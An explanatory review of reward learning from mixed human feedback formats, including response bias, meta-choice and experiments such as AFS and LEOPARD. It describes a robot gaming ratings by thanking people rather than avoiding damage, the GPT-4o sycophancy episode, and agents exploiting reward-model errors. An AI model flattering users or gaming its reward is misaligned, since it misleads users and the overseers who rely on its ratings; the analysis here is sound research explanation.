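| | P_r | P_c | V | C | Score | Score without P_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary safety label | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
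| Correction | 0.5 | 0.70 | 4 | 2 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

A robot that ignores accuracy would ask for the correction, while one that includes it would ask for the label.

Multiplying by P_c is still a crude way to allow for mistakes. Someone who answers yes/no questions by tossing a coin is right half the time, so the rule gives their answers half the full value, even though they contain no information. Their expected information gain would be zero.

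The program also has to estimate P_r. Wray and Zilberstein first group similar items and spend part of the budget asking about the most typical item in each group. The estimate for any other item is then

P_r = σ(1 − d) if the labeller answered about the typical item

P_r = σ(−(1 − d)) if they didn't

where σ is the S-shaped function from KTO and d is the distance to the typical item, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Right next to an item the labeller answered, P_r is 73%. Next to one they ignored, it is 27%, and far from either it is 50%. The formula can't go outside that range, so it would underestimate someone who always answers.

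Its advantage is that P_r depends on the item as well as the labeller, so unlike AFS's ψ(f), it can be higher near a vase than on empty floor. Wray and Zilberstein assume that someone who ignores one question will probably ignore similar ones, and they acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. They also note that estimation is unnecessary for some labellers. For example, a laboratory under contract may state how long its tests take and guarantee their accuracy.

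Their planner also differs from AFS in lowering the value of asking a reluctant labeller again straight after they fail to respond. AFS never makes a format less attractive because a request was ignored. Across five combinations of labellers, each tested on two datasets, the planner matched or beat Donmez and Carbonell's algorithms.

Systems that choose among kinds of feedback by human cost came later. *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2019) observed that earlier work on reinforcement learning either assumed a fixed cost for every query or ignored the cost to people. Its system learns to choose the type of feedback.

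### People who are busy, slow or strict

A person may also fail to answer because they aren't there. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2012), in *Is Someone in this Office Available to Help Me?*, studied a robot that sought help from people in an office building. Many were willing to help, but their own work limited when they could, and the nearest person wasn't always available, so the researchers had the robot plan routes that made it more likely to find someone free. A response probability for such a robot would have to depend on the place and time of day as well as the question's format.

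People who do respond also differ in how they give feedback. Anand and colleagues cite work by Huang, Aronson and Short (2024) that models differences in how often people give feedback, how long they take, how strict they are and how they are biased.

Delay matters most when people comment without being asked. If a robot crosses one square per second and the person takes two seconds to say "no", the robot may apply the "no" to a square two moves past the one where it broke the vase. AFS avoids some of this by naming the state and action in each request, but it still assumes that the answer comes immediately.

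How often a person comments affects what their silence means. Silence is good evidence that a move was fine if the person objects to nine out of ten bad moves, but almost no evidence if they object to only one in ten.

### What silence hides

When people don't answer, the robot learns more slowly. This also biases what it learns if people with one opinion are more likely to answer than people with another.

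Suppose 1,000 people each watch a household robot finish a job and may then rate it. The robot annoys 200 of them and satisfies 800. Annoyed people rate it 40% of the time and satisfied people 5% of the time, so it receives 80 bad ratings and 40 good ones. If the robot assumed that the people who rated it were typical, it would conclude that about 667 of the 1,000 were annoyed.

| How the robot treats silence | Estimated share annoyed |
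|---|---|
| Ignores it and counts only the ratings | 80/120 = 67% |
| Counts it as approval | 80/1,000 = 8% |
| Corrects for each group's response rate | 20% |

The last row divides each count by its group's response rate, which gives 80/0.4 = 200 annoyed people and 40/0.05 = 800 satisfied ones. A single response probability for the whole format can't make this correction, because dividing both counts by the overall rate of 0.12 still makes 67% of people annoyed. Collecting ratings from a million people wouldn't help either, because the proportions would stay the same.

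Silence is weak evidence here that a person isn't annoyed. Of the 880 silent people, 120 are annoyed, or 14%, compared with 20% of everyone. A robot given the response rates could use this evidence, but one that counted silence as approval would miss most of the annoyed people.

To find the response rates, a researcher has to reach people who didn't answer. Suppose the researcher contacts 50 of the 880 silent people at random, all 50 answer, and 7 are annoyed. That suggests about 123 of the 880 are annoyed, for a total of about 203 with the 80 who complained. These 50 extra answers would remove most of the bias.

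Biased ratings can still rank two versions of a robot correctly if response rates stay the same. They become dangerous when the robot can change who responds. Suppose it starts thanking people warmly, and the share of satisfied people who rate it rises from 5% to 20%. Good ratings rise from 40 to 160 while bad ratings stay at 80, so the share of bad ratings falls from 67% to 33%, although 200 people are as annoyed as before. A robot trained to improve its ratings would therefore learn to thank people instead of learning to avoid their vases.

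### Thumbs-up ratings at OpenAI

Something similar may have contributed to the problems with an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that such ratings can favour more agreeable answers, and it believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

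Rating was voluntary, so the people who gave ratings may not have been typical of ChatGPT's users. But the account doesn't show that non-response caused the problem. People may prefer flattery when they rate an answer, in which case the model would have learned to flatter even if every user had rated every answer. The update also combined several changes, so the problem can't be attributed to the ratings alone.

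The case does show why it is risky to choose a format only by how little effort it takes and how likely people are to respond. A thumbs-up does well on both measures, because it takes almost no effort and a popular product collects enormous numbers of them. Neither measure reveals that the answers reward something other than what the developer wants. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the users who tried it in a small test seemed to like it.

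### The choice of format as evidence

So far, the robot has chosen the format and the person has chosen only whether to answer. People who can choose the format as well reveal something by their choice. If someone hits the emergency stop when they could have pushed the robot onto another path, they probably thought that stopping was better than any push available. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between formats a *meta-choice*, and they model it in the same way as any other choice:

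P(format i | r) = exp(β₀ · R_i) / Σ_j exp(β₀ · R_j)

R_i is the average reward of the behaviour that would result if the person used format i. β₀ measures how reliably they pick the better format. The learner multiplies the probability of the person's choice of format by the usual probability of the feedback they gave within it.

Suppose a robot is about to break a vase, and the only way to push it past the vase scrapes a sofa. Reaching the far side is worth 2 points. The learner considers it equally likely that scraping the sofa loses 4 points and that it loses nothing.

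| | Stop the robot | Push it past | Chance of a stop at β₀ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sofa matters | 0 | −2 | 88% |
| The sofa doesn't matter | 0 | 2 | 12% |

The person stops the robot. A learner that ignores the meta-choice compares standing still only with continuing through the vase. Neither option touches the sofa, so this learner stays 50% sure that the sofa matters. A learner that accounts for the meta-choice becomes 88% sure.

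Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid with lava, where the person could correct the robot or switch it off. When every possible correction went through lava, switching off was the best choice, and a learner that considered the meta-choice became more certain that lava was bad. When the person used a good correction, the learner also inferred that reaching the goal mattered, because the person could have switched the robot off instead. The advantage of this learner over one that ignored the meta-choice grew as β₀ increased.

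The method can backfire if the person doesn't choose between formats with the robot's behaviour in mind. When simulated people picked a format at random but the learner assumed they had picked carefully, the learner's beliefs were badly wrong and its expected regret was high. When people chose with some care, a wrong guess about β₀ did little damage to the learner's beliefs. Jeon and colleagues therefore advise dropping the assumption of careful choice if a person seems to choose formats poorly.

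Someone might choose a format that isn't best for the robot's behaviour because it takes less effort. Jeon and colleagues suggest including effort in the model but don't test this. In the sofa example, suppose the effort of pushing a heavy robot takes 2 points off the value of pushing. If the sofa matters, the person stops the robot 98% of the time. If it doesn't, stopping and pushing are equally attractive, so they stop it 50% of the time. A learner that sees the person stop the robot should then be only 66% sure that the sofa matters, down from 88% when effort is ignored. If the effort takes off 6 points, almost everyone stops the robot whether or not the sofa matters, so the learner should stay close to 50%.

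A choice is stronger evidence when the person takes the harder option. If they push the robot despite the 2-point effort, the learner should be 97% sure that the sofa doesn't matter, compared with 88% if pushing were effortless. A robot therefore needs a reasonable estimate of C(f) even when it never chooses the format itself, because the effort affects what it should infer from each choice.

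## Whether mixing formats improves learning in experiments

The time a person spends answering in a second format could instead go to more answers in the best single format. A mixture is therefore worth using only if the learner learns more from it than from that format for the same effort.

### AFS in simulation

Anand and colleagues tested AFS in three simulated worlds. One was the vase room. In another, a robot crosses a city, where driving over grass does mild damage, or severe damage if the grass has puddles. In the third, a robot pushes a box past hazard zones and can avoid all damage by giving up one point to wrap the box first. An earlier preprint by Anand and Saisubramanian also used Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken dodges ten cars, with demonstrations and eye movements recorded from real players.

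In the other three worlds, a script played the person. It answered a request in format f with probability ψ(f), and AFS knew the correct ψ and C for every format. The main rivals were:

- always asking for the cheapest format
- always asking for the format the person was likeliest to answer
- rationality-based choice, Ghosal and colleagues' method of using β to find the format with the highest expected information gain
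- AFS with randomly chosen states.

In every world, AFS caused less damage than the best rival or about the same amount. The table shows what each robot spent on the task, excluding penalties for damage.

| | City | Vase room | Box pushing | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 | 61,661 |
| Rationality-based choice | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 | 71,717 |
| AFS | 49.2 | 63.0 | 46.2 | 1,727 |
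| True penalties known | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 | 3,760 |

Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that AFS avoids damage without substantially affecting the task. That understates the effect in the vase room, where AFS's task cost was 75% higher than that of a robot that learned nothing and 16% higher than that of one that knew the true penalties. In Freeway, avoiding damage also speeds up the task, because a car that hits the chicken knocks it back.

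Rationality-based choice spent little more than no learning did in the first three worlds, which suggests that it hardly changed the robot's route. The researchers say this is because its reward function doesn't fully capture the penalties for mild and severe damage. That is a weakness in how the method learns from answers, so its poor results don't show that AFS is better at choosing formats.

### Single formats and pairs

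The rival methods that pick the format with the lowest C or the highest ψ each use one format throughout, because C and ψ never change. That format isn't necessarily the best one, so Anand and Saisubramanian also trained robots on one format at a time. Corrections worked best, avoiding damage after relatively little feedback in every world. Demonstrations were less effective, and binary safety labels took many more answers, whether or not the person also graded the damage. The researchers object to relying on corrections because someone has to watch the robot constantly.

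The researchers then tried pairs of formats. Labels and comparisons each did considerably better when the robot also received corrections. But this would happen even if the robot learned nearly everything from the corrections. To show that mixing helps, a pair has to beat corrections alone, and the researchers' discussion only covers how much the weaker format improved.

The best order also varied by task. In box pushing with a small budget, asking for demonstrations before corrections led to less damage. In the vase room, the robot did better with corrections first. Anand and Saisubramanian argue that designers usually can't know the best order in advance, so the robot should choose as it learns.

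Some of this order effect may come from AFS. A learner that multiplies likelihoods reaches the same belief from the same answers in any order. But AFS keeps only one label for each action in each state, so a later answer may overwrite an earlier one. If a correction marks a move as safe and a demonstration later marks it as severe, the order determines which label AFS keeps.

### The robot-arm study

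In Anand and colleagues' workload study, 30 people aged 18 to 72 taught the robot arm to carry a soft toy and a rigid box past obstacles. Hitting a fragile obstacle counted as severe damage with the box and mild damage with the toy. Hitting a sturdy obstacle with the box also counted as mild damage. Every participant taught the robot under all four conditions, in varying order.

| Condition | Average penalty (standard error) | Workload, 1–7 | Competence, 1–9 |
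|---|---|---|---|
| AFS | 3.83 (1.21) | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| Rationality-based choice | 5.00 (0.00) | 2.64 | 6.68 |
| AFS with demonstrations only | 10.50 (0.37) | 2.56 | 5.88 |
| AFS with random states | 11.55 (1.57) | 2.26 | 5.88 |

The researchers say these penalties confirm their hypothesis that AFS causes less damage than its rivals, but they report no significance test for them. The gap between AFS and rationality-based choice is 1.17 points, about one standard error. Rationality-based choice has a standard error of zero, so it led to a penalty of exactly 5 for every participant, which could be a single mild collision. Testing AFS's average against 5 gives a p-value of about 0.34, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

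AFS was also less consistent. A standard error of 1.21 across 30 people implies a standard deviation of about 6.6. Since the average penalty was only 3.83, at least one robot must have had a penalty of about 15. Someone who cares most about avoiding the worst outcome might therefore prefer rationality-based choice, despite its slightly higher average penalty.

The evidence against the other two conditions is much stronger. Choosing states at random added 7.7 points to AFS's penalty, and using only demonstrations added 6.7, so choosing the right states mattered about as much as choosing the right formats. Demonstrations were also a weak single format, since corrections had worked best in simulation and AFS can mislabel safe moves after a demonstration. The study shows that a mixture can beat demonstrations as AFS interprets them, but not that it can beat the best single format.

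AFS didn't have a significantly lower workload than any other condition; the only significant difference in workload was between random states and rationality-based choice (p = 0.033). People rated the AFS robot as significantly more competent than the robots in the bottom two rows, but not significantly more competent than the one trained with rationality-based choice. They gave AFS's choice of states 3.14 out of 7 for how well it matched their own sense of what was important, which was lower than their rating of its choice of formats. Neither the state ratings nor the format ratings differed significantly between conditions.

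### Six formats in ten environments

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* covers more formats, all simulated. Four are ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The other two apply to groups of similar situations and actions instead of particular paths. In a *description*, the person scores a group, and in a *descriptive preference*, they say which of two groups is better.

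A script generated 10,000 pieces of feedback per format in each of ten environments: six movement tasks for simulated bodies, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. Each piece covered a segment of up to 50 steps, except in the two descriptive formats. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each format, then trained agents to maximise each model's predicted reward.

With error-free feedback, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, but demonstrations worked best in Swimmer, where a jointed body learns to swim. Other formats matched or beat comparisons across the environments. But descriptions had an unusual advantage because the script gave each group its true average reward, and few people could supply 10,000 such numbers accurately.

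The researchers then added roughly comparable amounts of error to every format. Descriptions were least affected, while ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward. Moderate noise sometimes improved the trained agent, especially with corrections. The researchers suggest that noise mostly flips judgements between nearly equal segments, so the model learns more from clear differences.

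The script simulated errors in demonstrations by adding random noise to recordings of expert behaviour, rather than having a worse player perform the task. This noise doesn't resemble the errors a person makes when struggling with a robot's controls, so the results don't show which format real people's mistakes would damage most.

The researchers combined the formats by averaging the predictions of all six reward models. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged body learns to run, the average matched the best single format. In Walker2d, another running task, it did no better than a typical single format and sometimes did worse. The average didn't beat the best format in either task, even though it used about 60,000 pieces of feedback, 10,000 for each model.

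Averaging can fail because it gives a bad model as much weight as a good one. For example, a model trained on comparisons might correctly predict that the detour round the vase is 2 points better than the short path, while a model trained on poor corrections predicts that it is 3 points worse. The average prediction is that the detour is half a point worse, so the robot takes the short path and breaks the vase. A learner that multiplied likelihoods could give the corrections a low β and largely ignore them. The researchers also tried giving less weight to models that were less certain of their predictions, but a model can be certain of a wrong prediction.

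Smaller mixtures did better in a preliminary trial in HalfCheetah, where feedback covered single steps. Every pair of formats without corrections outperformed either format alone. Corrections were the worst single format, and mixtures that included them did worse.

In AFS, by contrast, corrections were the best format. AFS uses a correction to label every action in a state, while the reward model here learns only that the expert's segment was better than the original. A format's usefulness therefore depends on both what the person does and what the learner infers from it.

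### Why an accurate reward model can train a bad agent

The researchers also measured how closely each reward model's predictions correlated with the true reward, but this correlation was a poor predictor of the trained agent's performance. In Ant, where a four-legged body learns to walk, the correlation was strong, but agents did poorly. In Humanoid, the correlation was weak for a model trained on demonstrations, yet its agents performed almost as well as the expert.

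One reason is that correlation measures accuracy across all recorded behaviour, while an agent looks for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward. The table lists five paths across a room, where each move loses 1 point and each broken vase loses 4. Its last two columns show what two made-up reward models predict.

| Path | True reward | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 moves, no vases broken | −8 | −10 | 1 |
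| 6 moves, one vase broken | −10 | −8 | 0 |
| 12 moves, no vases broken | −12 | −12 | 0 |
| 8 moves, three vases broken | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| 10 moves, five vases broken | −30 | −30 | 0 |

Model A has a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward but ranks the second-best path first, so its robot breaks a vase. Model B has a correlation of 0.49, but its robot takes the best path. A model trained on demonstrations can resemble model B, because it learns to separate expert behaviour from other behaviour without learning how bad the alternatives are.

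An agent can also reach situations that the recordings hardly cover. If the model overestimates the reward there, the agent will seek those situations out, even though they barely affected the measured correlation. Model B has the opposite problem, because if someone blocks the 8-move path, its robot has no reason to prefer the 12-move detour to breaking five vases.

### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons together

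*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* presents LEOPARD, a method that trains one reward model on all the feedback at once instead of training separate models. LEOPARD treats every demonstration as better than anything the agent has done so far. It can also learn from ranked demonstrations and from *negative* demonstrations, which show what not to do.

For each simulated task, the researchers found how many comparisons were enough on their own for a moderately good result, and did the same for demonstrations. The mixture used half of each amount. The table gives average final rewards over 16 runs, with standard errors.

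| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 4,960 ± 574 | 5,020 ± 555 | 5,650 ± 386 |
| Cliff Walking | −252 ± 2 | 580 ± 199 | 670 ± 116 |
| Lunar Lander | −163 ± 20 | −34 ± 26 | −140 ± 50 |
| Ant | 1,510 ± 491 | 3,000 ± 390 | 2,630 ± 322 |

The mixture came first in two tasks and second in the other two. Its leads over demonstrations alone are small enough to be due to chance. The clearest gap is in Lunar Lander, where demonstrations alone did better by almost two standard errors. The mixture looks like a safe choice for a designer who doesn't know which format suits the task, but it doesn't seem to improve on the better format.

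Cliff Walking, in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff, is the most relevant task for safety. Its averages leave out runs in which the agent kept falling. The researchers removed three of the 16 runs with demonstrations alone, two with half of each, and none with positive and negative demonstrations together. That last combination also had the highest average reward, 883. Sixteen runs are too few to be confident about the difference, but it makes sense, because an agent that has seen only safe routes may have to fall to discover the drop, which a negative demonstration can show it directly.

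LEOPARD also beat the usual sequence of demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards in all four tasks. In Half Cheetah, it scored 5,650 against 1,540 for the best version of the sequence. Part of the gap came from how the sequence was trained. In Ant, the sequence scored −766 at best, although its first-stage method scored 1,780 when all the feedback was demonstrations. The second stage may have erased some of what the reward model learned in the first. LEOPARD keeps training on both kinds of feedback, and it also used a ranking of the demonstrations.

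### When people can choose from several kinds of input

Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer (2025), in *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*, had 33 people with no experience of the robot teach an arm to play minigolf. In each of 40 rounds, the arm made two swings and the person marked which they liked, with the option of choosing both or neither. Fifteen people could do only this. The other 18 could also:

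- mark a swing as one to follow or one to avoid
- demonstrate a swing by moving the arm
- save a good swing and return to it later
- change the arm's speed
- change how much it experimented.

The group with more options got a median of 26.5 holes in 80 swings, compared with 5 for the other group (p = 0.0013). They also got their first hole sooner, after an average of 17.6 swings instead of 34.6, although this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08). They rated their satisfaction with the system at 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.31 for the other group.

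This is good evidence for giving people more control, but weaker evidence for mixing feedback formats. The speed control changes the swing directly, without the robot learning what the person wants. Someone who has found a good swing can also save it and reduce experimentation, which helps the arm repeat it. Only higher speed and less experimentation correlated even modestly with success. Marking swings to follow was popular but had no measurable effect.

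Only two people completed a demonstration, even though Beierling and colleagues had found that the task could be taught in fewer than 20 swings with a strategy that included demonstrations. The researchers suggest that people may have found demonstrating too much effort, not understood its value or felt intimidated by the robot. A method that starts by asking for a demonstration could meet the same reluctance.

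Some preferences are hard for a person to teach in only one format. Ngui and colleagues tested this with a cup beside a laptop, where the robot had to avoid only the laptop. None of their four models learned this preference from pushes that moved the robot away from both objects. When the person edited the scene by moving the laptop instead, one of the four learned it. The researchers made all the pushes and edits themselves and plan a user study, so nobody yet knows whether other people would think to edit the scene.

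### Comparing formats at equal effort

None of the robot experiments held people's actual effort equal. The AFS simulations came closest by allowing every method the same total effort, but the researchers invented the values for how much effort each format takes. In the arm study, average workload ratings were within 0.4 points of each other, which doesn't guarantee that people spent equal time. LEOPARD's mixture used half of each format's full amount, but those amounts were based on how much feedback the agent needed in order to learn, not how long a person would take to give it. In the minigolf study, both groups had 40 rounds, but one group could do much more in each round.

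Research on language models allows a better comparison because researchers can match costs in dollars. In budget tests, Raghavendra and colleagues found that mixtures usually did best at several price ratios once the budget was large enough. This is the strongest evidence that a mixture can beat a single format at equal cost, although it concerns writing answers, not avoiding physical damage.

Comparing feedback at equal cost rather than equal quantity can change which kind looks best. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, point out that studies of human and synthetic comparisons typically use the same number of each, although their prices differ greatly. When they spent the same amount on both, synthetic comparisons worked well for as little as $200 to $400. Human comparisons needed a budget about 100 times larger to catch up at training helpful models, and never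 caught up at summarising. The study compares sources of feedback, not formats, but the same problem affects formats. If a label takes a third as long as a correction, people in a test with 1,000 of each spend three times as long on the corrections as on the labels.
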